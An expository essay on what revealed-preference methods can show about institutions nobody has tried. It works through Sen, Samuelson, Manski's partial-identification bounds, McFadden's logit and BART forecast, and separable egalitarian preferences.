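# What Observed Choices Can Show About Unavailable Institutions and Egalitarian Aims

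## Choices, menus and egalitarian aims

Revealed preference is the practice, standard in economics, of inferring what people want from what they choose. An example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen shows that this inference depends on the options people have. Two people eat nothing all day. One is fasting in a house full of food, while the other is starving and has no food. A record of only what they ate would be the same for both. *Entitlements and Capabilities* (2021) attributes the difference between them to what each could have eaten. An account of well-being can therefore distinguish fasting from starving if it considers a person's ability to be nourished as well as whether she is nourished.

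A person's menu is the set of options they can actually choose from on a given occasion (economists also call it a choice set or feasible set). The faster had food on his menu and turned it down, which is some evidence that he ranks the fast above the meal. The starving woman had no food to turn down, so an observer can learn something about her menu from her empty plate, but very little about what she wants.

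The same ambiguity arises with institutions, which are sets of rules that bind many people at once. Nobody can choose to live under a tax that no legislature has passed, or to work in a kind of firm that nobody has founded. When people never choose an institution, they may not want it, or they may never have had the chance to choose it. This matters especially for egalitarians, because many of the arrangements they favour exist nowhere, and the people who would gain most from them often have the fewest options.

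### Samuelson's method

Economists of the 1930s explained what people bought by the utility, or satisfaction, that goods gave them, but had no accepted way to measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson's stated aim was "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics. Wong, in *New Theory*, quotes his later statement that a theory built from his new postulates "included all the elements of the previous analysis". *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes how the older practice of deriving choices from preferences was reversed, so that choice became the primitive concept and a preference ordering only a formal way of representing it.

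The central condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who chooses x from a menu that also contains y never chooses y from a menu that also contains x.

Suppose a commuter can go to work by bus, bicycle or train, and takes the bus. Under the method, she counts as preferring the bus to both the bicycle and the train. A month later a strike removes the train, leaving a menu of bus or bicycle. The axiom requires her to take the bus again. If she cycles, she has put the bus above the bicycle on one day and below it on another, and no single ranking fits both days. If she takes the bus, her two choices still don't show how she ranks the bicycle against the train, though her choice on a day without buses would. No ordinary day would show how she ranks the tram that the city once planned and never built, because the tram is never on her menu.

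Samuelson studied shopping, where prices and a budget fix the menu. Suppose bread costs $2 and milk $1, and a shopper spends $10 on four loaves and two cartons. Two loaves and five cartons would have cost $9, so that basket was on her menu, but she didn't choose it. The next week bread costs $1 and milk $2, and she buys the two loaves and five cartons for $12. Her old basket would have cost $8, so she could have bought it again but didn't, which violates the axiom. In general, the axiom requires that if she buys x at prices p when a different basket y costs no more (p·y ≤ p·x), then whenever she buys y at prices q, x must cost more than y (q·x > q·y).

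The method appealed to people because anyone with the receipts can check the axiom without measuring satisfaction. It can also show whether a change in prices left a consumer better off, which is what Samuelson wanted to learn from her choices, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*. If she can still afford her old basket after the change but buys a different one, she is better off by her own ranking. Two later results completed the theory. In 1950 Houthakker showed that a strengthened version of the axiom had the same implications for demand as the older theory of preference, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. People have also long distrusted what others say they prefer, because choosing means giving something up and answering a survey usually does not. *Stating the revealed preferences of choice* (Hawkins, 2025) reports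 that analysts still commonly treat revealed data as the "Gold Standard" and stated preferences, which people report in answer to questions, as a last resort.

All of this works only if the analyst knows the menu. In a shop, the analyst can get it from the price tags. A textbook chapter, *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory*, gives the usual picture of the general case, in which an agent ranks several foods, constraints rule out one of them (bread), and the agent takes the highest-ranked food that remains. Bread keeps its place in the ranking although the agent cannot have it. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether an unavailable option belongs in the ranking.

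### What people do and what they would do

On one reading, a preference is a pattern in actual choices. The commuter then ranks the tram neither above nor below the bus, because she has never had the option of taking a tram. A planner who concludes from her record that she does not want a tram is mistaken, and so is a campaigner who concludes that she secretly does, because there is no fact about whether she wants one.

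A preference may instead be what a person would choose if she had the option. The tram then has a place in her ranking, perhaps a high one, but it is hard to tell where because her behaviour may not show it. The tram might also change her tastes once it ran.

Both sides cite the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer for the view that preference is nothing beyond choice. Their essay *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) defended standard economics against colleagues who wanted to bring in psychology and brain science. A critical Econlib post (2006) grants their best argument, that if two fields are about different things, the results of one cannot contradict the results of the other. That seems right, and it means that brain scans cannot refute a theory of choice. But it does not justify inferring "she does not want it" from "she never chose it", since on this view wanting is another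 field's subject. Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, objects on the essay's own terms, arguing that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal, so a theory of choice alone is incomplete.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a looser version. Thoma (2021), *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, supports a behavioural interpretation in which preferring a to b means, roughly, that one does choose a over b or hypothetically would. She keeps mental states out of the definition because people choose in many ways, from habit, impulse, duty or long calculation, and because the same formal theory has been fruitful for rats and pigeons. An economist who leaves the mechanism unspecified can cover all these cases. Thoma (2020), *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that the analyst must describe the options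 as the chooser understands them. Beck repeats her example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. His choice does not show a preference for eating wasabi. The concession also applies to menus, because an option that a person has never heard of is missing from the menu she believes she has, even if the law and the market allow it.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, holds that a preference is a mental state, a person's comparison of two alternatives in the light of everything she thinks relevant. He argues against defining preference by actual choices, and his argument applies directly to missing options. If "prefers a to b" means "has chosen a over b", someone who never faced the pair has no preference between them. If it means "has never chosen b when a was available", the same person automatically prefers a to b. By the second definition, the commuter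 prefers the tram to the bus, and also the bus to the tram, merely because nobody built the tram. Hausman allows that hypothetical choice does better, but a hypothetical choice is a prediction, and it must rest on the person's present disposition to take the tram if she believed she could. He thinks such a disposition is already a mental preference.

Thoma is not persuaded, and argues in *Reply to Hausman* (2023) that when economists ascribe preferences, they should aim only to capture choice behaviour in the context they are studying, and ask afterwards which mental states best explain the pattern. Beck sides with the mentalists, arguing that their theories can be just as general. A theory can define a mental state by its causes and effects without specifying how the brain produces it.

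For unavailable institutions, the important distinction is between what people do choose and what they would choose, which is not the same as the distinction between behaviour and mind. Thoma and Hausman can both accommodate the tram. They differ mostly in what evidence they would think worth collecting, and even that difference can be small. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a paper on welfare economics, bases welfare on choice but still uses people's reports about their own well-being, because these help to predict what they would choose. Economists already rely on claims about what people would choose. In a passage Beck quotes, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe how economists routinely fit a utility function to choices from menus they have observed, then use it to infer choices from menus they have not. Whether this inference can extend to an option that nobody has had anywhere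 has to be settled by proof.

Sen objects to equating preference with choice. In a 1977 passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he does. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he went further and argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. He gives the example of a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choices violate the weak axiom because she ranks taking nothing above the apple on the small menu and below it on the large one, even though she is only declining to take the last apple.

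A defender of the axiom can remove the inconsistency by describing the options more finely, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" count as different options. But the analyst must already know that the guest cares about leaving something for others to describe her menu correctly. Her choices alone looked inconsistent and did not identify the small concern for fair shares that explained them.

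Describing options correctly matters even more in politics, where the options open to a person are usually acts, but she may care about a whole set of rules. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) describes someone who joins a riot against the government. His choice shows that he would rather riot than stay at home, but not that he wants a change of government, since he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stand aside.

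### Egalitarian aims

An egalitarian aim is a wish, held for its own sake, that goods be more equally shared or that people stand as equals. The first kind of aim is distributive and concerns how much each person has of goods such as income, wealth, schooling and years of healthy life. The second is relational and concerns whether some people can command, exclude or look down on others. One aim can be met without the other. If a servant earned as much as a clerk but still had to use the back door, a distributive egalitarian who looked only at pay would find nothing wrong, while a relational egalitarian would object to how the servant was treated.

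The best-known statement of the relational view is Elizabeth Anderson's essay "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999). Anderson argues that the proper purpose of equality is to end oppression and create a community in which people relate to each other as equals. She was responding to philosophers who thought its purpose was to compensate people for undeserved bad luck. On her account, distribution matters as a means, because people need enough resources to take part as equals.

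People also support equal arrangements for the benefits they expect from them. One voter backs a tax on large fortunes because she thinks it will reduce crime in her street, another because he expects to receive some of the money. Their support might vanish if a cheaper policy cut crime just as well, or if the money went to other people. A third voter would back the tax even then, because she thinks the wealth gap itself is wrong. Only she has an egalitarian aim in the strict sense. Since all three cast the same vote, telling their aims apart requires either a menu that offers equality and its benefits separately or evidence other than the vote.

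### Demands and claims

In economics, a demand is a willingness to give something up for a thing, together with the means to do so. A claim is what a person believes she is owed. Suppose a landlord has let two tenants' heating fail. The richer tenant would pay $500 to have it back by tonight and the poorer one could find $20, so their demands differ, but they have the same claim on the landlord. The poorer tenant may even refuse to name a price because she thinks nobody should have to pay for what they are already owed, and a careless analyst would then record her demand as zero. A person can also have a demand without a claim, as when someone offers a great deal for a neighbour's garden without supposing that the neighbour owes it to him.

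A claim can also fail to affect what anyone does. In Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Natasha decides, on reflection, to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians force her to stay in, they violate her freedom and change her behaviour. If they instead order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but Sen holds that they still violate her freedom. Her claim is to decide for herself, and an observer who saw only that she went out would have no reason to suspect that she had a complaint.

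People can't buy a voting rule or an inheritance tax, so demand for an institution has to mean being willing to choose it if it were available, or to give something up to bring it about. A claim to an institution is a belief that others owe it to people in one's position. That belief may be mistaken, and even a perfect record of it would not show that anyone ought to act on it. But a study that measures demand and presents the results as findings about claims is reporting on something it did not measure, and this is likely to disadvantage people with little money.

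This leaves two questions. First, can any number of choices among buses, bicycles and trains determine where a commuter ranks the tram, which is on nobody's menu? Second, the starving woman's menu lacks a meal that other people's menus include. If an aim is held mainly by people whose menus are that narrow, can someone who observes only choices detect it at all?

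## What existing choices imply about an option nobody was offered

Even if a commuter chose among buses, bicycles and trains for thirty years, as fares, service and weather changed, her choices would be consistent with any ranking of a tram the city never built. The proof is short and also applies to an untried tax or voting rule.

### The insertion result

Suppose that some ranking of the options other than d, the missing one, fits everything a person has chosen, meaning that she took the highest-ranked option on every menu she faced. We can add d to that ranking at any position, whether first, last or between any two neighbours, without changing the order of the other options. Because d was on none of her menus, the highest-ranked option on each menu stays the same. The new ranking therefore fits her choices exactly as well as the old one.

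With n other options, d could take any of n + 1 positions in her ranking, and her choices rule out none of them. The commuter has three ways of travelling, so the tram has four possible positions. More observations of the same kind may show whether she prefers the bicycle to the train, but they don't help place the tram, because each comes from a menu without it and the proof still applies.

The same result holds for a population. Option d could fit anywhere in each person's ranking, so if it were added to a menu, the share of people choosing it could be anything from 0% to 100%. Existing choices do limit the shares choosing the old options. If 60% of people choose a from the menu {a, b}, then after d is added, at most 60% will choose a and at most 40% will choose b. Anyone who chooses a from the larger menu ranks it above b, so they would also have chosen it from the smaller one, and the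 same reasoning applies to b.

Even this cap holds only if people keep their rankings when options are added. In *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture, Daniel McFadden (2001) calls this property consumer sovereignty and summarizes it as desire coming before availability. Sen's dinner guest, who takes an apple only when it is not the last one, lacks this property, as would a citizen who began to want an institution because it had become possible.

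Choices from menus without d don't show where people would rank it, so an analyst who wants to say more has to assume some connection between d and the things people have chosen. The analyst can calculate how much an assumption narrows the possible rankings of d.

### Borrowing choices from another region

Data and assumptions often narrow an unknown quantity to a range rather than a single value, which econometricians call partial identification. Charles Manski's *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (2007) applies this idea to menus that nobody has yet faced. Manski first uses observed choices to find every mixture of rankings that the population could contain. He then calculates the share of people who would choose a given option from the new menu under each mixture. The lowest and highest shares are the bounds.

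In the region where 60% choose a from {a, b}, suppose we assume only that everyone ranks the options without ties. The insertion result then implies that the share who would choose d from {a, b, d} could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Now suppose that a second region has the menu {b, d}, that 70% of its people choose d, and that the two regions have the same distribution of preferences. The upper bound falls to 70%, because anyone who would choose d from all three options must rank it above b, and only 70% do. The lower bound is 10%. Anyone who ranks d above b but would not choose d from the full menu must prefer a to d, and therefore a to b. Only 60% of people prefer a to b, so at least 10% (70% minus 60%) would choose d.

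Both bounds are attainable. The table lists the six possible rankings, the choices each one produces, and two populations that fit the data from both regions.

| Ranking, best first | Choice from {a, b} | Choice from {b, d} | Choice from {a, b, d} | Population with fewest choosing d | Population with most choosing d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | a | b | a | 0% | 0% |
| a, d, b | a | d | a | 60% | 0% |
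| d, a, b | a | d | d | 0% | 60% |
| d, b, a | b | d | d | 10% | 10% |
| b, a, d | b | b | b | 30% | 30% |
| b, d, a | b | b | b | 0% | 0% |

The two populations differ only in the 60% who rank both a and d above b. These people all rank a first in one population and d first in the other. Neither region's menu included both a and d, so nobody's choice shows which of the two they prefer.

Data from a third region would still not settle the forecast. Suppose its menu is {a, d} and 55% choose d. Then at most 55% can rank d first, since d has to beat a. At least 25% must rank it first, because 70% rank d above b and 55% rank it above a, so these groups must overlap by at least 25 points. The forecast still ranges from 25% to 55% even though every pair of options has been on somebody's menu, because each person faced only one pair and we don't know how much the two groups overlap. *Partial Identification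 of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, by Sher, Fox and colleagues, shows more generally that when different people face different menus, their choices only partly identify the distribution of rankings. One way to resolve this is to observe the same people across several menus.

Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, extended Manski's approach from short lists of options to shopping budgets at prices not yet observed. The old budgets divide the new one into patches, according to whether a basket would have been affordable at each set of earlier prices. Earlier purchases limit how many people would choose baskets in each patch, but not which baskets they would choose within it. These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without more information.

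All the narrowing in the two-region example comes from the assumption that the regions have the same distribution of preferences. Each ranking must be as common in one region as in the other, though people within a region can differ. This might be false for several ordinary reasons. The second region may have d because its people wanted it more and voted for it. People who like d may have moved there. Or living with d for a generation may have made people like it more. In each of these cases the 70% would overstate support for d in the first region, while a history of bad experience with d could make it an understatement. Places seldom get their institutions at random, so an analyst who uses choices from a place that has an institution needs some account of how that place came to have it.

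Sometimes the data can refute the assumption. If only 5% in the third region had chosen d over a, that would contradict the other two regions, which together require at least 10% to put d first. McFadden and Marcel Richter found the general test. For any list of choices from particular menus, the shares of people who made them can't add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could produce. In this example, 95% choose a over d, 70% choose d over b and 40% choose b over a, which adds up to 2.05, but no ranking can produce more than two of the three choices. The first two regions alone can't refute the assumption, because any share choosing d from {b, d} is compatible with 60% choosing a from {a, b}.

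If an institution exists nowhere, there is no other region where people can be observed choosing it. Its advocates can point to a city or country with something similar, but they then have to argue that people would rank the proposed institution the same as the similar one.

### A tax schedule that no one has faced

An income tax that no legislature has passed is more tractable than a pure case of d. A tax schedule offers a worker certain amounts of income for certain amounts of work, and even amounts she has never had are larger or smaller than ones she has.

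Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, starts with nearly the weakest assumption available, that people want more after-tax income and more leisure, and assumes nothing about how they trade one against the other. In his example, the present schedule taxes income at 15% up to $50,000 and at 25% above that, and a proposed schedule taxes all income at 20%. The tax on earnings of $100,000 is $20,000 under both schedules. The flat tax is higher on earnings below that level and lower on earnings above it.

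Consider a lawyer who would earn $150,000 by working full time, and who passes the $100,000 mark when she works two-thirds of it. She now works full time and keeps $117,500. Under the flat tax she would keep $120,000. Half-time work would bring her $61,250 today and $60,000 under the flat tax. She has already turned down the half-time job at the better pay, so she won't take it at the worse pay when full-time work has become more rewarding. Writing each option as a pair of income and share of time free, the argument is

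(120,000, 0) ≻ (117,500, 0) ≽ (61,250, ½) ≻ (60,000, ½).

The first and last comparisons hold because she wants more income, and the middle one holds because of the choice she made. The same reasoning rules out every workload below two-thirds time, so her one observed choice shows that she would keep working at least two-thirds time.

Her colleague earns the same wage but works half time. An analyst learns from his choice that he prefers $61,250 and half his time free to $117,500 and none. The reform would make half-time work pay $1,250 less and full-time work $2,500 more. He might switch to full time, stay where he is or cut his hours further, and his present choice rules out none of these. The chain of inference fails at its first step because his current hours would now pay less. A clerk who could earn at most $80,000 would pay more under the flat tax however many hours he worked. He would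 certainly be worse off, which an analyst can know without observing his behaviour, but he might choose any number of hours.

When two schedules cross once, an observed choice limits a person's behaviour under the new one only if she can reach the point where they cross and the new schedule would pay her at least as much for her present hours. Manski proves that the assumption that "more is better" supports no inferences beyond those of this kind. They rarely establish even whether a person would work more or less. The lawyer cannot work more because she already works full time, but someone on three-quarters time at the same wage could work more or less.

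An egalitarian is more likely to propose the reverse reform, from the flat tax to the progressive one, and the same reasoning then applies to different people. The half-time colleague would not raise his hours above two-thirds, and the clerk would certainly gain. We can infer nothing about the full-time lawyer from her present choice, even though her response is what the two sides of a tax debate usually argue over.

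Manski then asked how much stronger assumptions would help, using a simulated population whose preferences he set himself. The present schedule in the simulation took 20% up to $100,000 and 30% above it, and the proposal was a flat 25%. True revenue per person was $7,652 under the present tax and would have been $9,211 under the new one. An analyst who did not know the preferences would have arrived at these ranges for the new tax:

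| What the analyst knows or assumes | Possible revenue per person |
|---|---|
| Wages only | $0 to $18,969 |
| Also present working hours, and that people want more income and leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| Also that preferences have the same distribution within each of two broad wage groups | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Also that everyone's preferences follow one standard formula | $6,883 to $10,444 |

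The formula in the last row, known as constant elasticity of substitution, describes each person by two numbers, the weight she gives to income and how readily she trades it for leisure. This is a strong assumption, yet the present revenue of $7,652 lies inside even the narrowest range, so the analyst still couldn't tell whether the reform would raise or lose money. Manski also tried adding an assumption of the kind common in applied work, that everyone in a wage group trades income for leisure equally readily, and found that no population satisfying it could have produced the data.

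He concludes that economists do not know enough about people's preferences to evaluate income tax policies credibly. A government could not be sure that a new tax would balance its budget, or calculate how much better or worse off people would be. He also suspects that the current consensus that higher tax rates reduce work results partly from the models used to study the question. These models generally assume that hours worked move in one direction as take-home pay rises and that people in broad groups respond alike.

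An economist who thinks the standard formula is roughly right will find this verdict too severe. Many studies also examine what happened when governments changed taxes. Manski replies that we can learn about enacted taxes by comparing places or periods with different taxes, but these comparisons don't by themselves predict the effects of a tax that nobody has enacted. He would prefer data from experiments that assign people to tax schedules at random, like the American negative income tax experiments of the 1970s, from repeated observations of the same workers, or from surveys about what people would do.

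His model also makes the problem easier in a way that matters for egalitarian aims. The workers in it care about their own income and leisure, and it leaves out any effect of public spending on how they trade one for the other. Manski mentions preferences that depend on other people only to say that they would make the problem harder. Even a complete solution to his problem would show only how the lawyer responds to a progressive tax on herself, not whether she approves of one.

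### Forecasting from attributes

Transport planners can place the tram in a commuter's ranking by making a stronger assumption, that people value goods for their attributes. The economists Kelvin Lancaster and Zvi Griliches developed this idea in the 1960s. If a commuter cares about travel time, fare and the walk to the stop, her choices among buses and trains show how she weighs them, and a planner who knows the tram's timetable and fare can work out where it belongs in her ranking. The insertion result still holds for options known only by name, but the attribute assumption restricts where d can go.

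McFadden turned this idea into a working statistical method. In 1965 a graduate student at Berkeley, Phoebe Cottingham, asked him to help analyse how the California highway department chose routes for its freeways. He proposed giving each route a score, V, which added up its measured attributes, such as construction cost, length and the parkland it would take, each multiplied by a weight. The probability of choosing route i from a menu is then

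P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_k),

where the sum runs over every option k on the menu. This is the conditional logit model, and the analyst picks the weights that best fit the observed choices. Cottingham finished her thesis before his computer program was running.

The formula yields probabilities even though people are not choosing at random. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden treated each person's choice as determinate and used probability for what the analyst doesn't know about the person and the options. As with Samuelson's shoppers, the analyst has to know which options each person had. If a bus on the timetable never stops for some of the passengers, the estimated weights will be wrong for them.

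Suppose a planner forecasting demand for an unbuilt tram estimates weights of −0.05 for each minute and −0.4 for each dollar. The bus takes 40 minutes and costs $2, so it scores −2.8. The train takes 30 minutes and costs $4, so it scores −3.1. With only these two options, the formula predicts that 57% of passengers take the bus and 43% take the train. The tram would take 35 minutes and cost $3, so it scores −2.95. With all three options, the formula predicts that 33% of passengers would take the tram, 38% the bus and 29% the train.

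That number depends heavily on what the planner assumes about the things she didn't measure. Manski's 2007 article also considers attributes, but it takes utility to be a weighted sum of them and lets the weights differ from person to person in any pattern. Under those assumptions, nobody takes this tram. It is exactly halfway between the bus and the train in both minutes and dollars, so each person's utility for it is the average of her utilities for the other two, and one of them always beats it. The logit formula gives the tram a third of the passengers because it assumes that every option, including a new one, has some unmeasured appeal that varies from person to person. Both models fit the present split between bus and train.

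### The BART forecast

McFadden wanted to test his method on a form of transport that did not yet exist, and Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new electric railway around San Francisco, was under construction nearby. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and predict more traffic between two zones when they are larger and the journey between them is shorter. The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of all journeys to work. In Access Magazine, McFadden described the forecast as loosely based on gravity calculations "with a dollop of BART boosterism".

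His team surveyed individual travellers in 1972, carried out a larger survey in 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, once BART was running. They estimated the weights from journeys made before BART was an option and used them to predict how people would travel afterwards. The comparison in his Nobel lecture covers 631 people's journeys to work.

| Way of travelling to work | Forecast share | Standard error (points) | Actual share |
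|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 11.4 | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 10.7 | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 3.7 | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 2.5 | 6.2% |

The forecast of 6.3% against an outcome of 6.2% has become a famous success for the method. It deserves some of its fame, because the official forecast of 15% was more than twice the outcome. But the near-perfect match was partly luck, as McFadden acknowledged. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the model's forecast was roughly 1% to 11%, which was enough to cast doubt on the official figure but was also compatible with a nearly empty railway.

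The individual predictions were also much rougher than the total. Thirty-nine of the 631 people took BART to work, and the model had given them, on average, a 29% chance of doing so. It had given the people who drove alone a 4% chance of taking BART. Its predictions separated likely riders from unlikely ones, but the total was right because errors in each direction nearly cancelled out. McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that his team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent. They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using the bus.

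The published comparison also applied the old weights to the attributes of the options people had after BART opened, so it tests whether the weights carried over. A planner working years ahead would also have had to predict the trains' speed, fares and reliability.

Ridership also doesn't measure support. Someone who always drives might vote to build a railway because it would take other cars off the road, and a regular passenger might think it a waste of public money. McFadden's model was meant to forecast how many people would use BART if it existed, not how many wanted it to exist, which is usually the question about an institution.

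### What an untried institution would have to be like

A forecast like McFadden's can succeed only if four conditions hold, at least roughly. To see how well an egalitarian proposal meets them, suppose a country is considering a tax on large inheritances that would fund a $50,000 payment to every citizen at age 25, and that no country has tried it.

The new option has to break down into attributes that already vary on people's menus. BART came close to this, since minutes, fares and walking distances all differed between cars and buses. The importance of variation shows up in the logit formula itself. If some attribute is the same for every option on a menu, it adds the same constant c to every score, and

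exp(V_i + c) / Σ exp(V_k + c) = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_k).

The constant cancels when people compare the existing options, so they would make the same choices whether they cared about that attribute enormously or not at all. This extends the insertion result to attributes.

Existing choices can show how people value some parts of the inheritance proposal. People choose among jobs, loans and savings plans that differ in money, so an analyst can estimate what an extra sum is worth to them. But many supporters would want the proposal because it makes young people's starting positions more equal, and the distribution of inheritances around a resident stays the same whichever job, flat or bank account she chooses. She could emigrate to a more equal country, but she would also be choosing a language, a climate and a labour market. Surveys can vary attributes that no market does, as researchers have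 done with descriptions of workplaces, and McFadden thinks that well-designed hypothetical choices have made forecasts for new products much better. However, these surveys measure stated rather than revealed preferences.

The weights also have to carry over to the new setting. For the BART forecast to work, a minute on BART had to matter about as much as a minute on the bus. Where the weights were wrong, as with walking, the details of the forecast were wrong too. It seems doubtful that the weights would carry over under the inheritance proposal. A 24-year-old with no savings may accept a job she dislikes for an extra $5,000 a year because she needs a deposit on a flat. She gives money a high weight while she has no capital, but the reform is meant to give her capital, and once she had the grant she might well turn down the same job. Present choices are therefore the least reliable guide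 to behavior under an egalitarian policy for the people it would change most.

The new option must also have no important attribute of its own, and here the logit formula has a known weakness. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. We would reasonably expect half to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus. But in the formula, adding an option never changes the ratio between the shares of two existing ones, so driving and the red bus must still have equal shares. The blue bus has the same score as the red bus, so the formula predicts that a third of commuters will take each bus and only a third will drive.

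The formula goes wrong because it treats the blue bus's unmeasured qualities as distinct from the red bus's, when they are identical. Forecasters can correct this by grouping similar options, and McFadden used grouped versions of the model. But with a new option, someone has to decide what it resembles and how much special appeal it has. Past choices don't show whether a tram is more like a bus or a train. McFadden admitted that his team's way of assigning a specific effect to BART was much worse than later methods.

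It is even harder to say what the $50,000 grant resembles. It adds to a bank balance just as a legacy, a lottery prize or a gift from a parent does. But a young person might value getting it as a right, without having to be grateful to anybody, while a parent might resent the tax as an intrusion into what he does for his own children. These feelings could be strong, they pull in opposite directions, and they are about the arrangement as a whole. An analyst who leaves them out of the score is implicitly guessing that they add up to zero.

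Finally, wide uptake must not change the option itself. With 6% of commuters on BART, the roads and trains stayed much as the forecast assumed. If a third had switched, the roads would have been emptier and the trains fuller, and the forecast would have used the wrong journey times. The planner could still have tried to solve for travel times and passenger numbers together, because commuters can switch to the train one at a time. The inheritance proposal, however, would cover everyone from the first day. If every 25-year-old had $50,000, the price of small flats would probably rise. Parents might save less, or hand over their money earlier to avoid the tax, leaving the fund unable to pay the full grant. This brings back Manski's problem that present behaviour is consistent with a wide range of possible revenue. Voters would have to guess at these effects when judging the proposal, and their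 guesses can be badly wrong.

A pilot scheme would help with part of this. If a foundation gave $50,000 each to a few thousand people chosen at random, researchers could see how many spent it on tuition, a deposit or a business, and whether they turned down bad jobs. But the recipients would be buying flats at today's prices, among neighbours who had received nothing. Inequality in starting positions across the country would barely change, so the pilot could not show how much anyone wanted those positions to be equal.

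## Why concern for equality can leave no trace in market behaviour

Even with a full range of ordinary goods to choose from, someone can care a great deal about inequality and still buy exactly what she would have bought if she didn't care at all. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) shows when this happens. An example with two goods illustrates most of the idea.

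### One shopping list and different votes

A woman has $100 to spend on food at $1 a unit and clothes at $2 a unit. If she buys x units of food and y units of clothes, her utility is

U = √(xy) − β × (inequality among other people),

where β is the weight she gives to inequality. Her shopping is too small to affect how much other people have, so the last term is a fixed number while she is in the shop. She does best by making √(xy) as large as her budget allows, which means spending half her money on each good. She buys 50 units of food and 25 of clothes whether β is 0, 1 or 100. If clothes fell to $1, she would buy 50 units of each, again whatever β was.

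Now suppose she can vote on a tax that would take about $14 of her income, worth 5 units of utility to her, and would cut inequality among other people by 20. She gains 20β and loses 5, so she votes for the tax only if β is above 0.25.

| β | Food and clothes bought | Change in utility from the tax | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50 and 25 | −15 | Against |
| 0 | 50 and 25 | −5 | Against |
| 0.2 | 50 and 25 | −1 | Against |
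| 0.3 | 50 and 25 | +1 | For |
| 1 | 50 and 25 | +15 | For |

The shopper with a negative β enjoys inequality among other people, but her receipts look like everyone else's. An economist who used the receipts to value the tax would record a loss of $14 for each of the five shoppers, although two of them gain. The one with β = 1 gains the equivalent of $42 and would still vote for the tax if it cost her $56.

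These people vote differently because the ballot offers two levels of inequality, while every basket in the shop comes with the same level. An attribute shared by every option also cancelled out of the logit formula, but the result of Dufwenberg and colleagues does not depend on that or any other particular formula for utility.

### The separability theorem

In a working paper, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) start from the standard model of a competitive economy, in which firms maximise profits and consumers take prices as given and spend no more than their incomes. They change what consumers care about. In the usual model, consumer i ranks only her own bundles of goods, x_i, but here she ranks whole states of the economy. These include everyone else's bundles, x_−i, and a list B of everyone's budget sets, where a person's budget set is all the bundles that person could have afforded.

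A consumer's preferences can depend on other people's budget sets, so she can care about the options they have as well as what they end up with. In the paper's example, a person wants every family to be able to afford child care, whether or not they use it. If she has no children, this wish need not affect anything she buys.

Two definitions connect these preferences to behaviour. A consumer behaves "as if classical" if her purchases depend only on prices and her own income, and would stay the same if other people's consumption or budgets changed. Her preferences are separable if her ranking of her own bundles never changes with what other people have or could have. Separable preferences can take the form

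U_i = V_i(m_i(x_i), x_−i, B),

where V_i rises with m_i. The function m_i, which the paper calls internal utility, measures how good her own bundle is for her, leaving other people aside. In the example it is √(xy).

By Theorem 1, a consumer with separable preferences behaves as if classical. Conversely, if a consumer behaves as if classical at all prices and incomes, and her purchases vary smoothly with them, her preferences must be separable. Both parts of the theorem assume that she always wants more for herself and that each budget contains a single best bundle.

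The first direction is easy to prove. Whatever other people have, a higher m_i always means a higher V_i, so she picks the affordable bundle with the highest m_i, and other people don't enter into that choice. Heidhues and Riedel, in *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?*, give another way to see this. A shopper divides her money so that the rate at which she would trade one good for another equals the ratio of their prices. With separable preferences, that rate is

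(∂V/∂m · ∂m/∂x) / (∂V/∂m · ∂m/∂y) = (∂m/∂x) / (∂m/∂y).

Concern for others can change ∂V/∂m, the value she places on an improvement in her own consumption. But it changes the value of food and clothes in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the rate at which she would trade one for the other. In the example this rate is y/x, which is ½ at 25 units of clothes and 50 of food, the same as the price ratio.

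For the converse, suppose only that her purchases never respond to other people. She is still maximising something, so her purchases have the regularities of ordinary demand. For example, she spends her whole income and buys the same things if all prices and her income double. In 1971, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa showed how to work back from purchases with these regularities to a utility function that would produce them. Their result gives one function m_i that ranks her own bundles correctly whatever other people have, as separability requires.

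Theorem 2 extends this from one shopper to a whole market. If everyone in an economy has separable preferences, it has the same equilibria as an imaginary economy where the same people own the same things but care only about their internal utility. The possible prices, production and purchases are the same in both, so an economist with a complete record of them could not tell which economy had produced it.

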